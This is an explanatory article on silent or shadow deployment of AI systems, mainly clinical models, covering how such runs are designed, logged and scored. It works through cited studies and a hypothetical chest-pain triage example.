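# Silent deployment of AI systems as safety evidence

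## What silent deployment is and what it can measure

Silent deployment tests an AI system in the setting where its developers want to use it, before they let it act there. The system receives live inputs, such as the blood results of emergency department patients or the camera images from a car on the road, and a log records its outputs. The people making the decisions do not see those outputs, and no output takes effect. During the run, the work continues under the *operator*, the person or older system whose decisions do take effect. The new system's *proposed action* is what the log shows it would have done in a given case.

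Nobody carries out the actions that a silently deployed system proposes, so a hospital or carmaker can try an unproven system on thousands of real cases at little risk to anyone. For the same reason, nobody observes what those actions would have led to, and a developer who wants to argue from the log that the system is safe has to make assumptions about the outcomes. How much the developer has to assume depends on the claim.

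### Its names in different fields

Silent deployment was in use in air traffic control by 1995, under the name *shadow mode*. *The Center-TRACON Automation System* (Denery and Erzberger, 1995) describes a NASA tool that advises controllers on the landing order and runway assignments of arriving aircraft. NASA ran the tool in shadow mode on live radar feeds from Denver and Dallas/Fort Worth, and did not begin operational testing until engineers had fixed the design problems found in simulation and shadow mode.

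In driving, the term "shadow mode" came into use with Tesla. *Tesla to build self-driving tech into all cars* (Chapman, 2016) reported the company's plan to put self-driving hardware into every new car and run the software in "shadow" mode, gathering data on when it might have avoided or caused an accident. In a letter quoted by Automotive Testing Technology International, Tesla defined the term as meaning that features "run in the background without actuating vehicle controls". Academic work on driving also uses the term *silent testing*. *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation* (Wang, 2021) applies it to Virtual Assessment of Automation in Field Operation (VAAFO), a method in which a virtual car receives the real car's sensor data while a human or an earlier automated system drives.

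The usual term in medicine is *silent trial*. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, define it as an evaluation on patients in real time, with clinicians blind to the model's predictions so that the predictions cannot influence care. At their hospital in Toronto, it comes after a model's development and before its clinical evaluation. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, which covers 75 such evaluations, notes that researchers' names for them vary widely. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, list "silent evaluation", "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation" as synonyms, and *An Overview and Case Study of the Clinical AI Model Development* (2020) uses "shadow inference".

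Software engineers use the term *shadow deployment*, which *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) defines as running a new model in parallel with the production system without affecting it. An older, related practice is the *dark launch*. Facebook (2008) described one it ran while preparing to open its chat service to 70 million users. Facebook pages connected to the chat servers, requested lists of online friends and simulated sending messages, without showing anything on the user's screen. This showed whether the servers could handle the load. A dark launch of this kind provides no evidence about the new system's decisions, because there is no operator whose choices can be compared with them.

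The practice has since spread to AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using software tools. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes a shadow mode in which the agent works on real inputs while the surrounding software blocks every side effect, including writes to outside systems.

### Neighbouring kinds of test

Retrospective testing runs a system on existing records. Someone has usually cleaned those records, filled their gaps and determined the outcomes beforehand. In a silent run, the system receives inputs as the operator does, with some late and some missing, and the outcome has not happened yet. In replay, developers give a new system the recorded inputs of an earlier operation, such as old conversations with a chatbot, and collect its outputs. This counts as retrospective testing even when the recordings are only a day old.

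Showing the system's advice to the operator departs from silent deployment even if the operator still decides, because the operator can react to the advice. NASA's landing tool went through this change in 1996. *The Passive Final Approach Spacing Tool (pFAST) Human Factors Operational Assessment* (Lee and Sanford, 1998) describes how the tool's sequence numbers and runway assignments appeared beside each aircraft on the radar displays at Dallas/Fort Worth, where controllers could accept or reject a proposed runway. From then on, researchers could no longer tell from a controller's choice what that controller would have done without the tool.

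Limited live use goes further by giving the system real control over a small share of the work. In a *canary deployment*, the new system handles a little of the traffic at first and more as results come in. CORDIS's *Flight Information Exchange*, a description of a European air traffic project, says that a shadow-mode exercise processes all the live traffic data "without direct impact on air traffic", whereas a live trial has a direct impact and therefore needs its own safety work beforehand.

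Most published sequences place the silent run after laboratory testing and before limited live use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a technical text on systems that learn by trial and error, recommends offline evaluation, stress tests in a simulator, replay, shadow mode, a canary release (limited live use) with guardrails, and then full deployment. The network-traffic tutorial allows a model to go straight from shadow deployment into production. That may be tolerable for sorting network traffic, but a hospital that did the same would first see the consequences of its system's decisions when the system was already in use for every patient.

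### Notation, and an example

Some notation helps show what a log contains. Let X be a case, including everything the system receives about it before the decision. Let A be the operator's action and S the system's proposed action. Let Y(a) be the outcome if someone takes action a. A patient with chest pain has two possible outcomes, Y(admit) and Y(send home), and we can observe only one of them.

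For each case, the log contains X, A, S and, after a follow-up period, Y(A). If S and A are the same action, Y(S) equals Y(A), so the log contains Y(S) too. If they differ, Y(S) is a *counterfactual outcome*, meaning what would have happened if someone had carried out the proposed action. The log does not contain that outcome, and a longer run under the same rules will not add it.

Suppose Y is 1 when harm occurs and 0 when it does not. The rate of harm to expect from the system's actions then splits into two parts:

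E[Y(S)] = P(S = A) × E[Y(A) | S = A] + P(S ≠ A) × E[Y(S) | S ≠ A]

Here P is the share of cases and E is an average. The log gives both shares and the average harm in cases where the system and operator agree. It doesn't give the average harm the system's proposals would cause in cases where they disagree, the only cases where adopting the system would change anything.

The outputs must stay hidden because A may depend on S if the operator can see S. For example, a doctor who would have admitted a patient might see "send home" and send the patient home instead. The log would then record an agreement that the system caused.

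A hypothetical hospital AI system recommends whether to admit patients with chest pain or send them home. It runs silently on 100,000 patients while doctors make the actual decisions. In this example, harm means a heart attack in a patient who was sent home.

| Doctors' action (A) | System's proposed action (S) | Patients | Heart attacks in patients sent home |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Send home | Send home | 55,000 | 55 |
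| Admit | Admit | 30,000 | None, by definition |
| Admit | Send home | 10,000 | None, by definition |
| Send home | Admit | 5,000 | 25 |
| **All patients** | | **100,000** | **80** |

The *agreement rate*, the share of cases in which the proposed action matches the operator's, is (55,000 + 30,000) / 100,000, or 85%.

This definition of harm is a simplification, because patients also have heart attacks in hospital and a hospital stay carries other dangers. Counting only heart attacks among patients sent home sets Y(admit) to 0 for everyone, which limits the arithmetic to one kind of harm. The only number then missing from the table is how many of the 10,000 patients whom only the doctors admitted would have had a heart attack at home. The log doesn't contain it because those patients weren't sent home.

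### Four claims of rising strength

A developer with such a log in hand might claim any of the following:

1. The system runs correctly on live inputs.
2. Its outputs match a *reference standard*, meaning a judgement or a later fact against which someone scores the proposed action.
3. Its actions would cause little harm.
4. The whole operation would be safe with the system acting.

The order reflects how much the developer has to assume beyond what the log records. It is not an order of strict implication, because a system can depart from a reference standard without harming anyone.

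Silent deployment is best at showing whether a system **runs correctly**. In the chest-pain example, the hospital wants to know whether each blood result reaches the system before the doctor has to decide, whether the system returns an answer in time, and what it does when a result never arrives. The hospital can find this out from X and S, without Y. The European air traffic project uses its shadow-mode exercise to test little else. Control centres must show that they can process live radar data and flight plans quickly and stably enough.

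Some evidence suggests that live running finds faults that isolated tests miss. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), a preprint on upgrading the software components of robots and similar systems, compared shadow deployment with tests in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the live system. The sandbox caught 24 cases of policy drift per random seed (one repetition of the experiment), along with 18 stalls and 6 recovery failures. Shadow deployment caught 17 more cases of policy drift, as well as 8 cases in which a component's retries became unstable, a fault that appeared only under live timing. These counts come from one experiment, so they are better evidence that such faults exist than of how common they are in service.

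The further assumption is that the acting version will run as the silent one did, with the same software and data connections and under a similar load. A silent run does not test whatever turns a proposed action into a real one. If the chest-pain system's discharge orders would go to the wrong ward once it was live, a silent run would not reveal it.

Scoring a system on how well it **matches a reference standard** assumes that the standard is right and that it measures what the system was supposed to get right. Sometimes a later fact is a good standard. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a silent deployment at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, where a model predicted on admission how long each child would stay. Over six months in 2024, it made predictions for 1,052 admissions. The hospital stored the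 predictions where clinicians could not see them, so they could not have affected how long the children stayed. The researchers scored the predictions against the actual stays.

Even so, the operator's actions partly determine the later fact. Denery and Erzberger compared the NASA tool's predicted arrival times at the edge of the terminal area with the actual times. For predictions made 19 minutes ahead, the differences had a standard deviation of 333 seconds, which looks poor. The shape of their distribution suggested two overlapping sources of error, which Denery and Erzberger proposed were the tool's own miscalculation and the delay that controllers had deliberately added to coordinate traffic. If they are right, the tool's own error had a standard deviation of only 103 seconds. The same problem is more troubling in the chest-pain log. If a doctor admits a patient and treatment prevents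 a heart attack, the later fact is "no heart attack", and a careless scorer will mark the system's "send home" as correct.

**Causing little harm.** This claim is about what would have happened, Y(S), rather than what the system said, S. *AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials for measuring how a model behaves under natural conditions, using a nearby outcome that correlates with the one that matters. It treats *off-policy estimation*, which means estimating how one decision-maker would perform from data that another produced, as a separate form of evaluation. To estimate Y(S) from the log, a developer has to assume that cases where the operator took the proposed action can stand in for cases where the operator did not. For the chest-pain system, some of the patients whom the doctors sent home must resemble the 10,000 whom they admitted in every respect that bears on a heart attack.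 But the doctors presumably had reasons for admitting those 10,000, and some of those reasons may not be in X.

Y(A) alone can sometimes show that an action the software would have taken was unnecessary. Tesla worried that its radar would mistake overhead signs and bridges for obstacles and brake unnecessarily. According to the company's announcement, quoted in ITPro's *How Tesla's Autopilot radar will now learn from human drivers*, the car would silently compare when it would have braked with what the driver did. If several cars drove safely past the same object, Tesla would add it to a list of objects to ignore. If the driver did not brake and nothing happened, it is sound to infer that braking was unnecessary, though we still don't know what a sudden stop would have done to the car behind. When the driver braked but the software would have driven on, the log does not show what would have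 happened if the car had driven on.

Chapman recounts that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told reporters in 2016 that the company might one day impress regulators with a statistically significant amount of data showing that the technology would avoid crashes and save lives. That is a claim about Y(S) over millions of miles. More miles make the estimate of Y(A) more precise, but they don't supply the outcomes that no car recorded.

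Even if a developer knew Y(S) for every patient in the log, concluding that the system would operate safely would take a further assumption, because the log describes a hospital in which the doctors were deciding. According to the table, the system would admit 35,000 patients where the doctors admitted 40,000. The wards would be emptier, waiting times might change, and doctors who no longer made the first decision might examine patients less closely. The developer would have to assume that none of this matters much: that the system's own actions will not bring it inputs unlike those in the log, that future patients will resemble past ones, and that the people around the system will behave as they did when they could not see it.

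The assumption about people is the easiest to doubt. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review that sets out six stages for bringing such models into use, leaves automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily) and the overriding of advice to studies that follow the silent one, when clinicians can see the output. In a test of the NASA tool, Lee and Sanford compared 25 busy arrival periods at Dallas/Fort Worth in which controllers saw the advice with 12 in which they did not. Controllers reported about the same workload and no extra need to coordinate. But observers in the room found that, with the advice on screen, controllers talked significantly more about runways, landing order and spacing, and made half as many "point-outs", the arrangements by which one controller takes an aircraft through another's airspace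 while keeping control of it. Lee and Sanford concede that some of the extra talk may have come from the test itself. Traffic flowed better with the tool, so the change may well have been harmless or even welcome, but a silent run could not have revealed it because it began only when controllers could see the advice.

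## Setting up the run: the claim, the separation and the log

Before a hospital switches on the silent chest-pain system, it has to decide which of the four claims the run should support. The claim determines what the log must contain, and nobody can collect a missing field afterwards.

### The written plan

The hospital should write a plan before any data arrive, stating the claim, the harm, the conditions of use, the threshold for acceptance and the analysis. To show that the system runs correctly, the plan might require an answer within five minutes of the last blood result for 99.5% of eligible patients. To show that the system would cause little harm, the plan might require that at most 2 in 1,000 of the patients the system would send home have a heart attack there within 30 days. The log can't show whether the system meets the second requirement, because the doctors admitted 10,000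 patients whom the system would have sent home, and their outcomes at home are unknown. Writing the plan first lets the hospital find this problem before the run.

The conditions of use include when the system must answer, which is easy to get wrong. In *DEPLOYR*, Corbin, Maclay and colleagues (2023) describe Stanford's software for running models inside a hospital's medical records. They warn that developers sometimes select test patients by criteria that nobody could have known when the prediction was due. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) describe facing this problem with a model that makes a daily estimate of an inpatient's risk of developing *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection. Their study left out anyone who stayed less than three days, but nobody knows on the day of admission how long a patient will stay. For the silent run at the University of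 Michigan, they used the hospital's live census to find patients who had been there long enough.

An acceptance threshold has to limit both missed cases and false alarms. Kwong and colleagues tested a model that reads ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicts which infants will need surgery. Because a missed case would be especially harmful, they used earlier data to choose a cut-off that aimed for 90% sensitivity, meaning that the model would flag 90% of the kidneys that needed surgery. In the first silent run, the model flagged every kidney, whether or not it needed surgery. It would therefore have met a threshold that required only 90% sensitivity, even though it was useless.

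### Freezing the version

The results of a silent run apply to the version that produced them. The version includes everything that can change an output: the model, any prompt, the decision thresholds, and the code that preprocesses the inputs.

Preprocessing is easy to overlook, and in the Toronto kidney study a difference in image file format caused most of the model's drop in performance. Kwong and colleagues measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The model had scored 0.90 on held-out images from its original dataset but scored 0.50 in the silent run. The team first suspected that the score fell because the infants in the silent run were younger and more of the affected kidneys were on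 the right, but adjusting for age and side barely helped. The original images had been JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When the team converted the new images to JPEGs before running the model on them, the AUROC rose to 0.84.

The team had found the fix by studying the same cases that produced the 0.84, so that score was not an independent test of it. They retrained the model on the old and new images together and ran it silently on a fresh set of 711 kidneys, where it scored 0.92. McCradden and colleagues list choosing risk thresholds among the uses of a silent trial, but a hospital that picks a threshold this way also needs further cases to test it on.

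If someone has to repair the system during a run, the log should record the change, and the plan should specify whether the count starts again. If an outside company hosts the language model being tested, the hospital also needs a guarantee that the company won't update it during the run. Many published studies don't name the version they tested. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* examined 131 studies of commercial systems for reading eye images and found that only 35 reported the version. A buyer can't tell from the other 96 whether the product on sale is the one that was tested.

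### Hiding the output from the operator

Hiding the outputs depends mostly on where they are stored and who can open them. Ötles and colleagues kept the daily infection scores on a secure server that only the researchers used. In Toronto, a separate research team recorded the kidney predictions while the clinical team treated the infants as usual. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* adds that outputs must stay out of the medical record, where any member of staff might see them.

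The people who judge the outcomes should not see the outputs either. A cardiologist who sees the system's answer before deciding whether a doubtful case was a heart attack may lean towards that answer, and the reference standard would then depend partly on the system being tested.

### Keeping the operator's decision out of the inputs

Information can also leak from the operator to the system. Suppose a silent model rescores every patient in a hospital for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, every 20 minutes. At 14:00 a doctor thinks a patient looks septic and orders a blood culture. The order goes into the record, where the model reads it. At 14:20 the model flags the patient, and at 14:45 the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. In the log, the model appears to have given 25 minutes' warning, but the doctor had suspected sepsis first, and the model flagged the patient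 because of the test order.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this matters for a sepsis model made by the records company Epic and widely used in American hospitals. They took the model's scores from 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and changed only which predictions they counted. High scores could alert staff, so this was not a silent run, but the leak works in the same way.

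| Predictions counted | AUROC | Share of sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% |
| Those made before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% |
| Those made before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% |

Signs of treatment here include orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures and lactate blood tests. They came before the formal criteria in 84.8% of the sepsis cases. When the researchers used the blood culture order alone as the cutoff for predictions, the AUROC was 0.53, barely better than guessing. A developer who chose the analysis after seeing these results could make the same model look good or worthless, so the plan has to specify in advance which predictions count.

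Leakage may explain only part of the drop, because early predictions also have less data to go on. To check, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that did not use doctors' orders as inputs. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, when they removed the predictions made after treatment began. The AUROC of Epic's model fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47. Some of the loss therefore probably came from having less data, and the rest is consistent with the model relying on what doctors had already noticed. Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, called this reliance a suspicion in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

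The operator's decision can also get into the reference standard. According to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the developers of Epic's model had defined the onset of sepsis as the time the clinician intervened. A model scored against that definition gets credit for predicting what the clinician will do, but no credit for catching a case the clinician misses.

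Running on live data does prevent one kind of leak, information from the future. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, trained models to predict death in hospital using only the diagnosis codes that hospitals use for billing. The AUROC was about 0.97, but hospitals finalise those codes after discharge, and one of the strongest predictors was the code for brain death. Of 92 published models that predicted an outcome during the same hospital stay, 37 used such codes. A silent run would expose this mistake, because the final codes don't exist when the model makes its prediction. The sepsis leak would remain hidden, because the doctor's order is in the record at 14:20.

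Whether the order belongs among the inputs depends on the claim. If doctors will keep ordering tests as before and the model will only add a warning, the model will still receive the order in live use. Its accuracy is then real, although many of its warnings will come too late to help. If the hospital wants the model to decide who gets tested, the model will have to decide before there is an order, so it will lose an input it relied on throughout the silent run.

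Ramadan and colleagues recommend fixing the moment of prediction in advance and checking whether each input could have been known by then. For the chest-pain system, the hospital could collect the inputs before the doctor decides and leave out items such as a request for a cardiology bed. A silent driving system needs the same check, because if it receives the real car's deceleration, the human driver's braking for a pedestrian can reveal that something is in the road.

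### Matching live conditions

The silent system should get its data by the same route, at the same time and under the same load as in live use. At Michigan, Ötles and colleagues had developed their model using a research database that received records between a day and a week after staff entered them. That was too slow for daily predictions, so the team built a faster feed with a delay of less than eight hours, about the length of a nursing shift.

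With the faster feed, the model's AUROC was 0.767, compared with 0.778 on the previous year's database records. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so that difference could be chance. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, worsened more clearly, from 0.163 to 0.189. Ötles and colleagues attributed the decline mainly to how and when the data reached the model, and less to changes in patients and treatment.

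Corbin and colleagues saw a similar decline when they silently ran 12 models that predict whether a laboratory test will come back abnormal. All 12 had a lower AUROC than in retrospective testing. One possible reason they give is that some data that looked available in the research database could not be accessed when the models made their predictions.

An output that arrives after the doctor has decided should count as a failure, even if it is correct, because in live use the doctor would have had to decide without it. Late outputs may also cluster at the busiest hours, so leaving them out of the analysis would hide the conditions under which the system performs poorly. A late output may look better than a punctual one because more test results have come in by then. The plan should set a deadline and specify what would happen in live use if the system missed it, such as the doctor deciding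 alone.

Load matters for the same reason. If the hospital wants the system to handle every chest-pain patient but runs it silently on only one in ten, the run gives little idea of how long patients would wait for an answer on a crowded night. The hospital should then add artificial requests to bring traffic up to the expected level.

### What the log should contain

A usable log needs the following fields.

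| Field | Reason for keeping it |
|---|---|
| Every eligible case, including those the system did not score | Without the full list, cases that made the system fail drop out of the results |
| The input as the system received it | Investigators can see which data were missing and whether an error came from the data or the model |
| The output and the system's confidence in it | The hospital can check whether predictions made with 90% confidence come true nine times in ten |
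| When the input arrived and when the output appeared | These times show which outputs came too late |
| The version | Each result has to belong to one fixed system |
| The operator's action and its time | Analysts need the action for comparison and the time for finding leaks |
| The later outcome, its date and who recorded it | Analysts need it to score the proposed action, and need to know how far to trust it |
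| Missing outputs and the reason for each | A crash, a refusal to answer and an absent blood result call for different repairs |

The list of eligible cases should come from a source other than the silent system, such as the hospital census that Ötles and colleagues used, because whatever starts the recording can miss cases. The log should also record both when a decision was made and when it was entered. A doctor may decide at 14:00 and enter the decision at 14:30. If the log holds only the second time, an output from 14:15 will seem to have come before the decision.

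Stanford's software is one way to assemble such a log. When a model makes a prediction, the software stores the output with the patient's identifier, the time and the inputs. A second program later adds the outcome, such as whether the patient was readmitted to hospital within 30 days. The 12-model run lasted five weeks and cost less than $300 in cloud computing, excluding pay for the staff who built and maintained the connections.

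If people can correct records later, the log should also show who made each correction. GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, a guide for teams that let AI agents work on software projects, recommends recording whether a correction came from a person or an automated tool. Otherwise a team may score the AI system against another program's mistakes while believing it is comparing the system with human judgement.

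The same guide tells teams to save predictions at decision time and not to reconstruct them from logs. Running the model on old records later can give different predictions, because records change. Ötles and colleagues note that staff may backdate vital signs. A nurse might take a patient's temperature at 14:00 and enter it at 18:00 under the earlier time. A reconstruction of the 15:00 prediction would then use a temperature that the model couldn't have had. Ramadan and colleagues therefore advise developers working with old records to go by when the record system stored each item.

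That removes some of the hindsight, but reconstruction can't reveal a network failure, a slow response or an input lost in transit. A developer who already knows the outcomes could also rerun the model until the results look good.

### Consent and privacy

A silent run uses people's data even though it doesn't change their treatment. The ethics board at Michigan waived consent for the study by Kamran and colleagues because the risk to patients was minimal. The orthopaedic guide says that silent studies in the United States typically qualify for faster ethics review, but that the board must also decide whether the system counts as a medical device, which would bring further rules. Stanford instead used the live data in its 12-model run as part of the hospital's own quality-improvement work.

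Minimal risk is a reasonable ground for waiving consent to a silent run as long as nobody acts on the outputs. The risk to privacy is harder to call minimal than the risk to treatment, because the log duplicates some of the most sensitive parts of a patient's record and also documents individual doctors' decisions. Kwong and colleagues kept their model's outputs on the local computer, and Corbin and colleagues report that data never left Stanford's internal network. A hospital could protect patients further by deleting the inputs early, but it would then be unable to investigate errors. Restricting access and setting a deletion date seems a better compromise.

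Rules for studies that use AI may tighten. NetNewsLedger's *Canada’s privacy regulators call for binding safeguards around AI in health care* (2026) reports that Canada's privacy commissioners asked the country's research agencies, in a joint resolution, to update their ethics policies for such studies. The commissioners also want researchers to publish findings that a system did not perform as expected. The resolution has no legal force.

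### Whether to step in

Suppose a researcher opens the log and sees that the silent system would have admitted a patient whom the doctor has just sent home. Calling the doctor takes little effort and might save a life, but the hospital is running the system silently because it doesn't yet know whether the warnings are any good. When Kamran and colleagues counted only predictions made before any sign of treatment, about 19 of every 20 patients flagged by Epic's model did not develop sepsis. Acting on every such warning would expose many people to unnecessary antibiotics and take staff away from other patients. By calling, the researcher would also be using an untested system to guide treatment, and consent was waived on the assumption that nobody would do that.

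The researcher's response should depend on what they have learned. If the log contains a dangerously high potassium result that nobody has treated, the researcher should call the treating team, because the result shows the danger regardless of the system's output. If the system's output is the only sign of danger, a clinician outside the treating team could review the patient's record and call if the record itself gives cause for concern.

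This works only if someone reads the log while there is still time to help. A hospital could instead keep the log closed until the run ends, so that nobody knows of a warning and fails to act on it. That is defensible while there is no evidence that the system detects problems that doctors miss, but much harder to defend once early results suggest that it does. The plan should specify who may read the log and when, what would oblige them to call, and what result would end the run early. The ethics board should see these rules before the run starts.

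Stepping in also changes the data. In the chest-pain example, the doctors sent home 5,000 patients whom the system would have admitted, and 25 of them had heart attacks. Suppose a researcher had called back the 1,000 whom the system rated most at risk, including 15 of those 25. If the hospital had admitted all 1,000 in time to prevent the 15 heart attacks, the log would show 10 among the remaining 4,000 patients. The heart attack rate among patients the doctors sent home against the system's advice would fall from 5 to 2.5 per 1,000, so the disagreements would seem half as important as they were. The agreement rate would rise from 85% to 86%, but only because the system's ratings had led the hospital to admit 1,000 more patients. The total number of heart attacks would fall from 80 to 65, which would make the doctors look safer than they are when working alone.

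The better the system is at finding patients in danger, the more of its correct warnings disappear this way. Corbin and colleagues describe the same effect in models already in use, which can become "victims of their own success" when staff treat the patients the models flag. Leaving the 1,000 patients out of the analysis doesn't help, because the 4,000 who remain are those the system rated at lowest risk. The log should keep the doctor's first decision alongside the changed one, with the time of the call and the reason for it. Analysts can then show how the results vary under different assumptions about what would have happened to those patients without the call.

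### The CANAIRI consortium

Medicine has no agreed standard for most of these choices. The Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials (CANAIRI), an international group led by the ethicist Melissa McCradden, is trying to produce one. The Australian Institute for Machine Learning's *Project CANAIRI takes flight* (2025) traces the project to her work at the Toronto children's hospital where Kwong and colleagues later tested their kidney model. By February 2025, the group had a 30-member steering committee and planned to review the literature, interview people who run silent trials, survey experts as a basis for practical guidance, and produce materials for patients, clinicians and developers.

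The Australian Institute for Machine Learning's *Project CANAIRI* calls for silent trials to cover more than accuracy. It proposes the name "translational trial" for a version that also considers how people would work with the tool, whether it fits the hospital's operations, what it costs, and the legal, ethical and environmental issues it raises. A hospital can study some of this, such as the cost and the computing demands, while the outputs stay hidden. To learn how doctors would respond to the advice, it would have to add interviews or simulated cases.

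In February 2026, Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* reported that no formal guidelines for silent trials existed and that CANAIRI was still developing its own. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review from July 2026, still describes silent evaluation methods as variable and not yet standardised. McCradden would like silent trials to eventually become mandatory before hospitals adopt AI tools.

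## Scoring the outputs against live data, the operator and expert review

The hospital can start scoring the chest-pain system on the first day of the silent run, because some faults show up before any patient's outcome is known.

### Faults that show before any outcome arrives

The first scores are counts of how many eligible patients reached the system, how many it gave an answer for, and how many of those answers came in time. *STEP* (Campanella, Croken and colleagues, 2026) describes software that keeps such counts for silent trials in pathology. Three institutions used it to run a model that predicts from an ordinary stained tissue slide whether a tumour has a mutation in the EGFR gene. The software searches the laboratory's records on a schedule, sends each eligible slide to the model and stores the result. The search may miss an eligible case, the slide may be unavailable, the computing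 job may crash, or the result may arrive too late to be useful. If the model crashes or returns something unreadable, the software can record a failed result, so the case stays in the count. Because successive searches overlap in time, the software also checks that it hasn't already submitted the same slide to the same version of the model.

Campanella and colleagues state that none of this establishes that a model is safe. It does establish how many cases any later score leaves out. If the chest-pain system answers "uncertain" for 2,000 patients, leaving them out will probably make its score look better than it should, since they are likely to be the hard cases. For unclear test results, one option in the FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) is to calculate everything twice, counting them all as positive and then all as negative.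 The hospital could do the same, counting the uncertain answers all as "admit" and then all as "send home".

Other faults produce no error message. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, a study that used existing records to predict deaths in intensive care, lists several that its researchers found in their own software. They had linked two laboratory values to the wrong source. They had also filled in missing values differently when training the model and when running it, which changed the AUROC on one dataset by 0.13. The software ran normally, and the researchers found the faults only by checking its intermediate outputs.

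During a silent run, the hospital can catch such faults by watching the distributions of inputs and outputs. If the laboratory starts reporting troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, in nanograms per litre instead of nanograms per millilitre, every value becomes a thousand times larger. A system that used to propose admission for 35% of patients might then propose it for nearly all of them. A jump in the admission rate is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove there is a fault, because the patients themselves may have changed.

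### The Toronto kidney trial

In the first Toronto silent run, the kidney model flagged all 523 kidney images, 136 of which were from kidneys that surgeons operated on. In earlier tests, it had flagged 92% of the kidneys that needed surgery and 31% of those that did not. At those rates, it should have flagged about 245 of the 523. Anyone counting the flags could have seen the problem within days, without waiting to learn which infants had surgery.

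The AUROC of 0.50 supports the same conclusion. Kwong and colleagues report its uncertainty range as 0.50 to 0.50, and a range with no width suggests that the model was giving almost every image the same score.

Converting the images to the original file format repaired the ranking, but the model still raised many false alarms. *Specificity* is the share of unaffected cases that a model correctly leaves unflagged. These are the results for the version that used images alone:

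| Test | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Held-out images from the original dataset | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent run, images as received | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent run, images converted to JPEG | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Second silent run, retrained model | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

In the second silent run, the model ranked kidneys at least as well as in the original tests, but its specificity was lower. Sensitivity and specificity depend on the cut-off the developers set, but the AUROC, which measures ranking, does not. On the new images, the cut-off meant to give 90% sensitivity gave 99%, so it was probably too low for them. *Validation is not enough*, a study of clinical AI systems in use, describes a related failure, in which a model still ranks cases well but its predicted probabilities drift away from the actual rates.

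The second run covered 711 images, 75 of them from kidneys that surgeons operated on. At the rates in the table, the model flagged about 74 of those 75 and about 305 of the other 636, so roughly four in five flags were false alarms. How much that matters depends on what doctors would do with a flag. Kwong and colleagues want the model to spare infants invasive tests, but a false alarm could lead to more of them.

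The 99% sensitivity also rests on fewer children than it seems to, because the team treated repeated scans of the same child as separate cases. The 75 images came from 28 children. Kwong and colleagues report a sensitivity above 90% in every subgroup and take this as support for the model's safety. But the 100% they report for girls comes from six images, and the 100% for infants with both kidneys swollen comes from one, which is too few to rule out a serious failure in either group.

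Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if surgeons operated on it. They acknowledge that the decision to operate may depend on families' preferences, the surgeon's judgement and changing guidelines. If surgeons operated on a kidney that would have recovered by itself, flagging it still counted as a correct prediction. An AUROC of 0.92 therefore shows that the model was good at predicting which kidneys these surgeons would operate on, but it is weaker evidence that the model could identify which kidneys needed an operation.

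### Agreement with the operator

The hospital needs a reference standard to judge whether a proposed action was right. It can use what the doctor did, what experts think on reviewing the case, or what happened to the patient later. The doctor's action is the easiest to obtain because the log already contains it. The chest-pain system has an 85% agreement rate with the doctors' actions.

One problem with scoring a system by its agreement with doctors is that doctors make mistakes. *A study to derive a clinical decision rule for triage* cites research suggesting that emergency departments misdiagnosed 4.6% of heart attacks in Canada and 2.1% in the United States. It adds that doctors' decisions about whom to send home vary, and often reflect how much medical and legal risk they think they face. If some doctors admit patients mainly to avoid being sued, a system that sends the same patients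 home will get a lower agreement score, even though its decision may be better.

Agreement can also hide mistakes that the system and the operator share. In an FDA example, 220 people take a new test and an older, imperfect one. A reference standard then establishes who has the condition.

| New test | Older test | People | With the condition | Without it |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 | 1 |
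| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 | 165 |

The tests agree on 211 people, or 95.9%. Both are wrong about seven of those 211, including six who have the condition. The new test misses seven people with the condition in total, and the tests agree on six of them.

Low agreement is just as hard to interpret. A new test will often disagree with the old one whether it is much better or much worse. The FDA notes that no statistical method can tell these two situations apart without information about who has the condition.

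A single agreement rate also combines two kinds of disagreement, and one may be much more dangerous than the other. In another of the FDA's examples, two new tests each agree with an older test on 96.5% of 572 people, but one new test is negative for 19 people who tested positive on the older test, and the other for only one. The FDA therefore recommends reporting agreement separately for positive and negative results. The chest-pain system agrees with the doctors on 92% of the patients they sent home and 75% of those they admitted. Its overall rate would still be 85% if the two kinds of disagreement were swapped, so that it would send home only 5,000 of the patients the doctors admitted but would admit 10,000 of those they sent home.

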